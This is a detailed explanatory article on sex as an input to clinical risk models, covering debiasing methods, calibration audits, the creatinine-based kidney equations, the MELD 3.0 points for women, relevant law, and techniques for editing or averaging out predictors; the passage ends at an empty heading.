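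Before any penalty was applied, the networks tended to be well calibrated within each group, even when AUC differed widely between groups. For readmission, the AUC was 0.66 in Black patients and 0.77 in Hispanic patients. Penalties on differences between groups' predictions among patients with the same outcome, which are meant to achieve equalised odds, nearly always reduced performance in every group and made calibration worse. At its strongest setting, one such penalty, meant to equalise predictions between women and men who were readmitted, left those predictions further apart than before.

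Some of the simpler penalties, which push the groups' overall distributions of predictions together, were exceptions. One raised the AUC for readmission in Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Another, applied to sex, had little effect on performance, possibly because calibration suffers little when groups have similar risks. In that hospital's data, 4.5% of women and 5.7% of men were readmitted. By the formula for the error from holding down the effect of sex, making the average predictions equal would put each sex's average prediction off by only about 0.6 percentage points.

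A later study by some of the same researchers connects these losses to treatment decisions. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) predicted the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. They compared ordinary training with several fairness methods at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, from clinical guidelines. No fairness method consistently gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on all patients together. Where one did slightly better, it was because it happened to improve calibration near the threshold.

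They then varied the strength of an equalised-odds penalty. A weak penalty cost little or no net benefit and even improved calibration a little, because the original model had overestimated everyone's risk. A strong penalty squeezed the predictions towards the average and reduced net benefit in every group. Most of that loss came from poor calibration, which led doctors to treat at what was effectively the wrong threshold. The lower AUC did less harm. (An extreme case is Anderson and Visweswaran's neural network for urinary infections, which was almost useless after debiasing.)

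Adjusting the thresholds for the poor calibration recovered much of the lost net benefit. In the example cohort, this would undo the debiasing, because the larger effect of sex that the developer kept out of the model would affect treatment through the thresholds instead. The averaged-out model's predictions are 6 points too high for women and 6 points too low for men, so the corrected thresholds are 36% for women and 24% for men. The hospital would then treat every man and no women, as it would with the refitted model.

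Pfohl and colleagues' argument for ordinary training assumes that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate in all groups and that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers what happens when treatment places are limited. The hospital then has to set the threshold higher than is clinically ideal, and giving more places to the group that benefits least may reduce the total benefit. If there is no limit, each group can have whichever model serves it best without harming the others.

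Moving places from men to women can have very little effect on the number of useful treatments. Out of every 1,000 patients in the example cohort, 150 men and 75 women have both the marker and *Z*. A hospital with 200 places that uses the full model and treats the highest-risk patients first would select all 150 men, at 57% risk, and 50 of the women, at 55%. Giving 25 of the men's places to the remaining 25 women would lose, on average, half of one useful treatment. Any further shift would replace men at 57% with women at 45%, losing six times as many useful treatments per place.

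### Narrower gaps and higher error rates

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) tested three common fairness methods on 366,825 courses of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. The models predicted which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them extra support. Among patients who didn't drop out, the share wrongly flagged was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients.

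That gap is much larger than the difference in actual dropout, which by the study's counts was 60% for Black patients and 53% for White patients. This may be because the models predicted dropout weakly. Their AUCs were between 0.66 and 0.69, so most predictions probably lay close to the average of 54%. If the cut-off was near 50%, a few extra points of predicted risk could put a large share of Black patients above it. Similarly, the refitted model in the example cohort turns a 14-point difference in risk into a 100-point difference in treatment.

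Reweighting by race and outcome cut the gap to between 1 and 5 points. Exponentiated gradient reduction, the method Anderson and Visweswaran used, did the same. Setting separate cut-offs for each race worked best for three of the four kinds of model, leaving gaps of 1 to 3 points, but left a gap of 20 points with the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's predictions were too close to 0 or 1 for changing the cut-off to make much difference.

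Smaller gaps often came with more errors for at least one group. Separate cut-offs reduced false alarms among Black patients while increasing them among White patients, and in some cases false alarms rose in both groups. After reweighting, the gap in false alarms between younger and older patients grew from 5.3 to 7.5 points in the boosted trees and from 4.4 to 7.4 in the neural network, although the paper's text describes these changes as reductions. A gap can shrink because errors fall in the worse-off group or because they rise in the other, so a study needs to report the error rates for each group, as this one does.

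### Debiasing "without compromise"

Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, report a much better result. They compared five ways of making a logistic model of postpartum depression fairer by race before its use in a New York health system. At a threshold of 30%, removing race and retraining lowered sensitivity only slightly, from 95% to 94%, and raised precision, the share of flagged patients who really had the condition, from 48% to 70%. The three versions that used reweighting had similar AUCs and precision, but their sensitivity was only 66% to 72%.

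These figures are enough to calculate the net benefit for the 8,007 deliveries in 2019, 9.8% of which were followed by a depression diagnosis.

| Version | Sensitivity | Precision | Net benefit per 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 48% | 5.0 |
| Race removed, model retrained | 94% | 70% | 7.6 |
| Three reweighted versions | 66–72% | 70–75% | 5.6–5.8 |

Liu and colleagues chose the version without race, and write that debiasing improved fairness without compromising performance. That seems right for this choice between models, but removing race probably didn't cause the improvement. When they kept the original coefficients and set the race inputs to zero, precision rose only to 54%. Most of the gain came with retraining, which would probably have helped a model that included race as well. The study doesn't include a retrained model with race and without reweighting, so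 it can't show how much race itself contributed to performance.

It isn't clear why reweighting lowered sensitivity so much. Kamiran and Calders's weights leave the overall outcome rate unchanged, and at this hospital's rates they should shift each group's log-odds by only about 0.4. Since the AUC stayed the same, the reweighted models still ranked patients well, and a lower threshold might have recovered many of the missed cases.

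Calibration is also measured against recorded diagnoses, which may be incomplete. Doctors at the hospital diagnosed depression about half as often in non-White patients as in White patients, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the doctors missed cases. The retrained model flagged non-White patients 0.49 times as often as White patients, close to the ratio of 0.48 in the recorded diagnoses. A model can be perfectly calibrated to each group's records and still reproduce the doctors' omissions, in which case calibration within groups is a poor guide to how a debiasing method affects true accuracy.

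### Finding errors that averages hide

Checking calibration separately for women and men can miss errors that cancel out within each sex. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, used a test that doesn't need a list of subgroups in advance. It trains additional models on part of the data to predict where the original model is wrong, then checks those predictions on the rest. They applied it to leading entries from a 2020 melanoma detection competition. The entries often overestimated risk, and on a new set of images they had calibration problems that their AUCs couldn't have revealed. That set contained only 603 images, with too few from people with darker skin to test the models on that group.

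Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, distinguish where a model makes errors from whether it makes different errors for comparable people from different groups. Their method sorts patients into "pockets" of people whose characteristics predict the outcome in a similar way. It then uses a different set of patients to measure the average error in each pocket and compare the groups within it.

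One test of the new method used APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict deaths. Earlier work had found that the score predicts too many. The method located much of the problem in a low-risk subset containing half of the patients, where the score predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. In simulations with an error planted for one demographic group, the method located the error better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It needs at least 100 patients from each group in a subset, and it can miss errors unrelated to the outcome.

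When a model has lost its strongest predictor, the result of such an audit depends on whether the auditor still has that predictor. In the example cohort, an auditor who lacks the marker and forms pockets by *Z* finds no errors for either sex in the refitted model, but finds that the averaged-out model is 6 points too high for women and 6 too low for men. An auditor who has the marker and looks at the patients who carry it finds that the refitted model underestimates the women's risk by 28 points and the men's by 16, a gap of 12 points between patients with the same marker result. The averaged-out model underestimates both by 22 points.

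## When is greater reliance on sex a fault?

A model relies too much on sex when it uses sex in place of something about the patient that the hospital could find out at reasonable cost. This accounts for 12 of the 14 percentage points of the effect of sex in the example cohort's refitted model, which uses sex to estimate a marker that the developer deleted. But some sex terms correct for a laboratory test that gives different results in equally ill women and men, and deleting such a term can leave women with less care than men who are just as ill.

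### What a sex term can carry

Sometimes a sex term reflects biology that affects the outcome. For example, men don't get ovarian cancer, and women's risk of heart attack rises later in life than men's. A sex term can also correct for sex differences in a marker such as troponin, whose normal range is lower in women. It can also substitute for individual information that the model lacks, as it does once the marker is removed.

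The coefficient for sex can combine a biological effect, a correction for a poor measurement, and a stand-in for something unmeasured, and its size doesn't show how much each contributes. A developer can partly separate them by adding a better measurement and refitting the model. If the effect of sex shrinks, part of it was a correction or a stand-in. An effect that doesn't shrink may reflect biology or something still unmeasured.

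### Who has grounds to complain?

One view is that a model should use sex wherever doing so improves care. A doctor who estimates risk from sex is usually trying to help the patient, whereas an employer who guesses at an applicant's ability from sex may gain at the applicant's expense. A woman in the example cohort who doesn't know whether she has the marker has no reason to want the hospital to ignore her sex. At the 30% treatment threshold, she would do better under the refitted model than under the averaged-out one, which would often treat her needlessly.

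The opposing view is that nobody should be judged by the average of a group. The refitted model's predictions are right for women as a whole, but that does not help a woman who has the marker. On average, the model estimates her risk at less than half its true value.

Every prediction rests on averages, including the 10 points that the model adds for *Z*, and this is the usual reply. She can still point out that the hospital could have looked at her marker. She can also say that many models use sex as an input, so the same people may lose out repeatedly, whereas errors from unrelated inputs tend to even out over a lifetime of medical care.

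Her objection is strong when the model uses sex as a stand-in for something else. It is weak when sex corrects for a test that understates women's illness, because a model that ignored sex would then judge women by an average taken mostly from men. When sex reflects a biological difference in risk, the strength of the objection is somewhere in between. A patient can't reasonably demand that a model ignore a real difference in risk, but she can ask how anyone knows that the difference is biological.

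Whether greater reliance on sex is a fault also depends on why the predictor was deleted. If it was deleted because the clinic has no laboratory, a woman with the marker has more reason to object to the missing test than to the model. The case against the sex term is stronger if the developer deleted the predictor because it recorded doctors' behaviour. Suppose doctors order antibiotics more readily for men, and the recorded definition of sepsis requires antibiotics. After the developer deletes antibiotics from the model, the sex term can absorb part of the difference in prescribing, so the model can keep part of the distortion that the deletion was meant to remove.

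### Creatinine and the kidney equations

A sex term can correct how a model interprets creatinine while also standing in for muscle mass. Muscle produces this waste product and the kidneys clear it, so a high level in the blood suggests poor kidney function. Women have less muscle on average and therefore produce less creatinine. When a woman and a man have the same reading, her kidney function is usually worse.

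The equations that American laboratories commonly use come from a research collaboration called CKD-EPI. For creatinine above a reference level κ, the 2021 version is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

where κ is 0.7 mg/dL for women and 0.9 for men. The 2009 version also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, and its female multiplier was 1.018.

Sex affects the estimate through both the factor of 1.012, which alone would raise a woman's result by 1.2%, and κ, which has a much larger effect in the other direction. With a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL at age 50, a man's estimated filtration rate is 74 and a woman's is 55. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the rate stays below 60. At the same age and creatinine, if the creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, a woman's estimate is 25% lower than a man's in both versions.

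Dropping race and refitting the equation hardly changed its reliance on sex, because similar proportions of the women and men in the data used to fit the equations were Black (28.5% and 33.9%). Under the omitted-variable formula, multiplying that difference by the logarithm of 1.159 gives a predicted fall in the female multiplier from 1.018 to about 1.010, close to the actual 1.012. The estimated decline per year of age also shrank, from 0.71% to 0.62%, because the Black participants were older, at 53 on average compared with 44.

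Accuracy changed more. When the researchers checked the equations against measured kidney function in other patients, the 2009 version, which included race, overestimated it by 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in everyone else. Deleting the race multiplier without refitting produced an underestimate of 7.1 units in Black patients. Refitting without race produced an underestimate of 3.6 in Black patients and an overestimate of 3.9 in others. Removing race widened the gap between the two groups' errors from 3.2 units to 7.6, with or without refitting.

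Critics of the race term argued that race is a social category and that a single multiplier ignores the variety within each group. The second argument also applies to sex, since a muscular woman and a frail man both get the wrong correction. The sex correction also differs from one set of patients to another. In *Study variation in estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR)*, a 2026 reanalysis by source study, the female multiplier was 0.917 in one study and 1.081 in another, and their 95% intervals don't overlap.

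### A marker that needs less correction

Cystatin C is a small protein that the kidneys also filter, and its blood level depends much less on muscle. Equations that use it need a smaller adjustment for sex.

| Equation | Marker | Woman's estimate compared with a man's, same age and readings |
|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009 | Creatinine | 25% lower |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | Creatinine | 25% lower |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | Creatinine and cystatin C | 16% lower |
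| CKD-EPI 2012 | Cystatin C | 7% lower |
| EKFC 2023 | Cystatin C | The same |

(The figures for creatinine assume a level above 0.9 mg/dL.)

The last equation comes from *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, by Pottel, Björk and colleagues. It includes neither race nor sex, and it estimated kidney function more accurately than commonly used equations in patients from Europe, the United States and Africa. The man who says that a creatinine equation overestimates his muscle mass can therefore ask for a better test.

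The right sex adjustment for cystatin C may not be exactly zero, since the CKD-EPI data put it at 7%. But most of the 25% adjustment for creatinine evidently comes from creatinine's dependence on muscle. A better measurement reduced the need to adjust for sex and improved accuracy, whereas deleting race from the creatinine equation widened the gap in errors between groups.

### Extra points for women awaiting a liver

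In the United States, a score called MELD largely determines the order in which patients receive donated livers. It runs from 6 to 40 and predicts death within 90 days on the waiting list. The score uses creatinine and, until 2023, did not adjust for sex. In *Improving Liver Allocation*, Cafarella (2022) makes the case for a new version, MELD 3.0, on behalf of the national transplant network's liver committee. Under the old score, women got 1 to 2.4 fewer points than men with similar kidney function, and were more likely to die waiting or become too sick for surgery.

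In a German study, *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, women who received transplants and weren't on dialysis had lower creatinine than the men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL) but worse estimated kidney function (52 against 69 mL/min). The older score would therefore have rated the women's kidneys as healthier than the men's.

MELD 3.0 adds 1.33 points to every woman's score. It also adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, to the formula and lowers the cap on creatinine from 4.0 to 3.0 mg/dL. The committee acknowledged that it was using sex as a stand-in for something else. Cafarella writes that the underlying issue is low muscle mass more than sex, but muscle mass isn't widely or objectively measured in these patients. Cystatin C wasn't widely available either, and the usual kidney equations still contained race. Height was a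 candidate, but it overlapped heavily with sex, which had the larger and more consistent effect.

The 1.33 points are thus partly a correction and partly a stand-in for muscle. The 2021 kidney equation gives a rough idea of how well they fit. Assuming normal albumin, the table shows how many MELD 3.0 points a woman would gain if the score used the creatinine level of a man with the same estimated kidney function.

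| Woman's creatinine (mg/dL) | Man's level for the same kidney function | Points she would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.91 | 2.7 |
| 2.8 | 3.56, counted as 3.0 | 0.8 |
| On regular dialysis | Both counted as 3.0 | 0 |

The first row is zero because the score counts any creatinine below 1.0 as 1.0. Adding a flat 1.33 points is about right for a woman whose creatinine is near 0.9, but it is half of what a woman with a creatinine of 1.5 would need. For a woman on dialysis, creatinine does not explain the added points. In the German study, a fifth of the women who received a liver were on dialysis.

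This means that creatinine alone can't justify the points for every woman who receives them. The points may still be right in those cases, because the developers estimated them from deaths on the waiting list and not from kidney function, so they may reflect other differences in risk between women and men. For the typical patient, the points seem to match the difference in creatinine well. In another German cohort, described in *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization*, converting women's creatinine to male-equivalent values added a median of 2.2 points to the older scores and only 0.3 to MELD 3.0.

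Giving more livers to women leaves fewer for men, and men on the waiting list could fairly object to this if the new score were inaccurate for them. In the developers' test data, however, it moved a net 33 of the 221 women who died into a higher category, along with a net 12 of the men who died. Overall discrimination rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.869. A man with little muscle has a better complaint, because his creatinine also understates his illness and he gets no extra points to correct for this.

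Some of the reasons people give for the points have little to do with prediction. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ allocation, mentions women's greater psychological distress and poorer quality of life after a transplant. Those may be reasons to help women, but they aren't evidence about who will die within 90 days without a liver. If a model includes them, it is no longer a risk model, and patients can no longer check its sex term against outcomes.

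### Did the points work?

Three comparisons of the periods before and after July 2023 all show the gap narrowing, although one of them concludes that the change failed.

| Comparison | Measure | Before: women, men | After: women, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDedge | Died or became too sick within 90 days | 13.5%, 9.8% | 9.1%, 7.4% |
| UPMC | Received a liver within 90 days | 46.0%, 51.7% | 50.6%, 53.8% |
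| UPMC | Survived 90 days | 91.5%, 93.6% | 92.1%, 93.2% |
| Di Napoli and colleagues | Survived 180 days on the list | 92.9%, 93.9% | 92.3%, 92.8% |

The first row comes from a 2024 conference talk reported in MDedge's *MELD 3.0 Reduces Sex-Based Liver Transplant Disparities*. Women's share of transplants also rose, from 37.3% to 42.1%, but a good part of that increase is explained by the rise in their share of new patients on the list, from 40.4% to 43.7%. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) summarises a multi-centre study of the years before and after the change.

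Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, found no significant narrowing of the survival gap between women and men, and call this a failure of MELD 3.0. They estimate that the gap fell from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points. Their standard errors imply a 95% interval for that change running from a widening of about 1 point to a narrowing of about 2, so the data are consistent with both a halved gap and an unchanged one. Their headline figure, a 16% higher hazard of death for women, pools the periods before and after MELD 3.0, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new score.

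None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the 1.33 points. Outcomes also improved for men in the conference data, probably because machines that preserve donated livers had made more of them usable. Creatinine was also only part of the problem, and women still had a median score of 29 at transplant, compared with 27 for men. Small patients have trouble finding a liver that fits, and a score that measures how ill people are can't do much about that. Di Napoli and colleagues point out that a tall woman gets the same 1.33 points as a short one.

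### Whose sex, and which one?

A yes-or-no term for sex also requires a decision about how to code transgender patients. The transplant network now records birth sex separately from the sex a hospital uses to calculate MELD. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, found that the two differed for 96 of more than 28,000 candidates registered over two years. The median score at listing was 21 for trans women and 16 for trans men, and 69% of the trans women had received a liver, compared with 49% of the trans men.

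Duong and colleagues suggest that trans men may be at a disadvantage. This is possible, but the sex term explains at most 1.33 points of the 5-point difference between the groups, and with about 50 people in each group, the difference in transplants could be due to chance. If the sex term is meant to correct for muscle mass, neither option for sex on the form is quite right, because hormone treatment changes muscle mass. Measuring cystatin C would avoid much of this problem.

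### Separate cut-offs for women and men

Some developers leave the model unchanged and adjust the decision instead. In *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026) followed 96 young adults with unstable ankles for two years. Twenty-eight of the 49 men injured the ankle again, compared with 13 of the 47 women. Sex was the strongest of 14 predictors in their preferred model, a penalised logistic regression with an AUC of 0.81.

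With one cut-off for everybody, the model detected 93% of the men's reinjuries and 62% of the women's, and its false alarm rate was 38 percentage points higher for men. Separate cut-offs reduced the larger of the two gaps by 57%, from 38.4 to 16.4 percentage points, without retraining. These estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 21.0 to 67.0 points before and 4.4 to 43.1 after. Correctly flagging one more or one fewer woman changes the women's detection rate by almost 8 points. With another kind of model, the reduction was only 13%.

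Even a precise 57% wouldn't show that anyone received better care. Hwang, Son and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise sensitivity plus specificity. In a well-calibrated model, that cut-off equals the group's outcome rate, here about 57% for men and 28% for women. A man with a 50% risk of reinjury would then go without help while a woman with a 30% risk received it. In net-benefit terms, the hospital would be counting a needless treatment as three and a half times as harmful for a man as for a woman, although nothing about ankle exercises suggests such a difference.

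The term "sex-specific thresholds" covers both separate troponin limits and separate thresholds for predicted probability, but the two have different justifications. Separate troponin limits adjust for sex so that a reading means the same thing in women and men. If a model is calibrated within sex, a predicted probability already means the same thing in both, so using different thresholds needs some other justification, such as a treatment that works better in one sex.

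The sex term in the ankle model is more suspect than the cut-offs. Among athletes generally, women sprain their ankles about twice as often as men, but in this study men sprained theirs more often. The study didn't record which sports people played or how hard they trained, and the men may have played riskier sports. If so, the model is using sex as a proxy for sport, which a clinician could ask about in a minute.

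### When ignoring sex doesn't help

Leaving sex out of a model doesn't guarantee equal performance. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, rebuilt published models on the records of 299 patients with heart failure, about a third of them women. They tried four sets of inputs, some with sex and some without, and four training sets, including one with equal numbers of each sex and one with only women. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the models missed a significantly larger share of deaths among women than among men, by 3 to 18 percentage points, and a fairness algorithm didn't solve the problem.

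Different death rates can't be the reason, since 32% of both sexes died. The inputs seem to be less informative about women. Among men, the average ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) was 8.2 points lower in those who died than in those who survived. Among women, it was 4.4 points lower. Age also distinguished those who died from survivors better among men. Only 34 women died, so some of this could be chance. Adding a fixed amount to every woman's risk would catch more deaths but also cause more false alarms, and it wouldn't make the ejection fraction more informative.

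Models trained on a widely used set of Indian liver records have a similar weakness. The rate of missed disease was 24 percentage points higher in women than in men with logistic regression, and 21 points higher with a random forest. After the researchers balanced the sexes in the training data and reselected the inputs, the gap was still between 10 and 23 points, depending on the kind of model. Women whose disease was missed would have no reason to object to a model that relied more on sex if it detected their disease.

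### What the law requires

Neither American nor European law forbids clinical models from using sex. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both neural networks and printed flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but the decision didn't remove the duty to look for tools that use sex.

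The duty depends on whether sex is an input, not on how much it matters, so it would require the same search for the example cohort's original and refitted models, although sex has seven times the effect in the refitted one. A developer could exempt a model from the search by removing sex, even if that made its predictions worse for women, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The justification for including sex is also likely to matter. HRSA's notice *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect* describes the MELD adjustment as making it easier for women "to access transplantation". The committee's argument that the older score misjudged how ill women were seems a safer defence than a wish to raise the number of women who receive transplants.

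Since January 2025, a separate American rule has required companies that sell certified health-record software to let users see how the predictive tools they supply were developed and tested, including whether sex, race or age is an input. The companies don't have to disclose how much these inputs affect the predictions. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirements, so a hospital that relies on the disclosures should check which version of the rule is in force.

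The European Union's AI Act classifies AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Developers of such software must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent those biases. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

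A 2004 EU directive bans sex discrimination in services offered to the public, which generally include health care. It allows women and men to be treated differently if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. A sex term that corrects creatinine would probably pass that test in a hospital where creatinine is the only kidney marker available. The term would be harder to defend as necessary in a hospital that routinely measures cystatin C, and harder still if the developer created the need for it by removing a sound marker from the model.

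## How can a predictor be weakened without loading its effect onto sex?

A developer can prevent the shift onto sex by training the model with the suspect predictor included and taking it out afterwards. In the example cohort, this keeps the effect of being male at 2 percentage points, compared with 14 after removal and refitting. But the average prediction is then 6 points too high for women and 6 too low for men. Only a better measurement of what the predictor measures reduces the effect of sex and keeps the average predictions right for both sexes, and one isn't always available.

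### Edit the model after training

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which learned rules that people could read, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

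The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma as an input, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care and so looked safe to send home. They chose logistic regression instead, because they could find its coefficient for asthma and set it to zero or make it positive.

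Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project with a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

In this model, the curve for age is flat until 50, climbs quickly from 66 and levels off around 90. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The most accurate version of the model also had ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and again linked asthma with a lower risk. Because the terms are added together, a developer can erase the one for asthma, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the others.

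In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep potentially offending inputs in the model, let it become as biased as it can, and only then delete or edit terms. Deleting asthma before training could hide the problem without solving it. Caruana and colleagues note that dropping an input and retraining changes the remaining curves, because the inputs are correlated. The curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease could then absorb part of asthma's misleading effect, much as sex absorbs the marker's effect in the example cohort.

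Caruana and colleagues centre each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients, and they write that deleting a term therefore doesn't bias the predictions. This is exactly true of a model that adds up percentage points, like the one for the example cohort, but only roughly so on the log-odds scale. If a logistic model used the marker alone and a developer deleted its centred term, the model would predict a 24% risk for everyone, although 29% have the outcome. The developer should therefore reset the baseline after deleting a term. The developer also has to delete any pair terms that involve the deleted input, or it will still affect the predictions.

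A developer can also weaken a predictor without deleting it. Halving the marker's effect by hand, from 40 points to 20, leaves the effect of sex at 2 points but makes the average prediction 3 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. Halving it with a penalty during training would raise the effect of sex to 8 points.

### What happened when doctors edited models

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that displays each curve of an additive model and lets doctors smooth, flatten or delete parts of it. One of the models edited with it predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, using data from 26,564 patients. Body temperature was its strongest input, but the predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had delayed treatment to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. A doctor on the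 team flattened the dip so that these children wouldn't look healthier than they were, and kept most of the curve. When a dominant predictor misleads over only part of its range, editing that part loses far less information than deleting the predictor.

The team also edited the pneumonia model, which gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. They raised these patients' predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points, and two of the 28 patients affected became false positives. GAM Changer showed that the edit disproportionately affected women, because women live longer. The model's term for sex hadn't changed, so a test that switched patients' recorded sex would have missed this. After an edit, a developer should also compare the old and new predictions for women and men separately.

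Neither example shows that editing improves care. The team measured the effects on a sample of the training patients. Accuracy on past records is also a poor test of the asthma edit, because the patients in those records received intensive care. Caruana notes that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under the usual care, but not a doctor deciding what care to give.

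Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, tested edits to a risk model on patients kept out of training. They used 15,589 intensive-care stays at a German hospital to predict who would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. Two senior doctors and the developer spent four hours examining the model's 85 terms and deleted 18, including five that involved a clotting test the hospital had started to measure differently in 2019.

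The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. Most of the gain probably came from deleting five pair terms, because the model had scored 0.681 before the researchers added them. Deleting the other 13 terms seems to have changed the AUC little. Sex wasn't in the model, so the study can't show how editing changes the effect of sex. The team struggled to decide which terms to delete because most had some flaw, and they expect another team would have chosen differently.

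### Average the predictor out

Deleting a term works only if the model has separate terms, but averaging out works with any model, including a neural network. The developer trains the model with the marker, then calculates each patient's risk twice, once as if the marker were present and once as if it were absent. The final prediction weights the two by how common the marker is in the whole population:

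averaged-out risk = 0.45 × risk with the marker + 0.55 × risk without it

In effect, a refitted model does the same calculation but uses the marker's frequency among patients of the same sex. The table shows the difference for patients without *Z*.

| | Assumed chance of having the marker | Predicted risk for a man | Predicted risk for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker removed, model refitted | 60% for men, 30% for women | 31% | 17% |
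| Marker averaged out | 45% for everyone | 25% | 23% |

(Reweighting the cohort to balance the marker between the sexes, then deleting it, gives the same predictions as averaging out.)

Economists and actuaries developed this method to average out a protected attribute without shifting its effect onto permitted inputs. In the example cohort, the developer instead uses it to average out a clinical predictor without shifting that predictor's effect onto the protected attribute.

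Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, consider models that set prices or decide eligibility. The law may forbid these models from using race, sex or age but allow correlated inputs, such as postcodes and credit scores. Pope and Sydnor's method keeps the permitted inputs but stops them from acting as proxies, and it preserves accuracy better than banning those inputs. They illustrate it with data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers.

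*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as its own, and calls the result a discrimination-free price. In the paper's invented example, women make more claims than men and account for 85% of smokers. An insurer that ignores sex would expect 0.229 claims per smoker, partly because most smokers are women. Averaging the expected claims of male and female smokers, weighted by each sex's share of all customers, lowers this to 0.200.

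The new prices cover only 110.8 of the 112 claims, so Lindholm and colleagues raise the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3%, which restores the total. A similar adjustment can't repair the averaged-out model in the example cohort. Assuming that more than 45% of patients have the marker would raise everyone's predictions, which would reduce the errors for men but increase them for women. Assuming 60% for men and 30% for women would correct both, but it would also reproduce the refitted model.

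An insurer that must charge women and men the same price accepts that one sex will subsidise the other. A hospital has no comparable reason to overestimate women's risk by 6 points. The insurance literature explains how to average out a predictor, but it doesn't justify doing so in a clinic.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, describe the reverse shift, from a protected attribute onto a correlated predictor. In their example, biased lenders set interest rates by salary and race. If a developer drops race and retrains, the model uses postcode in proportion to its correlation with race. Averaging the model's predictions over race prevents this. Methods of this kind kept relatively high accuracy in tests on artificial and real data.

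A newer method, from *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026), would be less useful here. It looks for the smallest change to the assumed probabilities that makes a price insensitive to the protected attribute, with the requirement that the expected loss stay unchanged for customers with the same permitted characteristics. An insurer's price can include a margin for unusually large losses, which the method can still adjust. A risk model's prediction is a plain average with no such margin, so if the marker took the place of the protected attribute, this requirement would fix every prediction at the refitted model's value, and the effect of sex would be 14 points again.

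Averaging out a variable also requires data on it for the training patients. In *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues present a neural network that can learn when only some records include the protected attribute, but they tested it only on artificial data. Some combinations of inputs may also never occur. For example, a model can't sensibly average a complication of pregnancy over men.

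### Measure the same thing better

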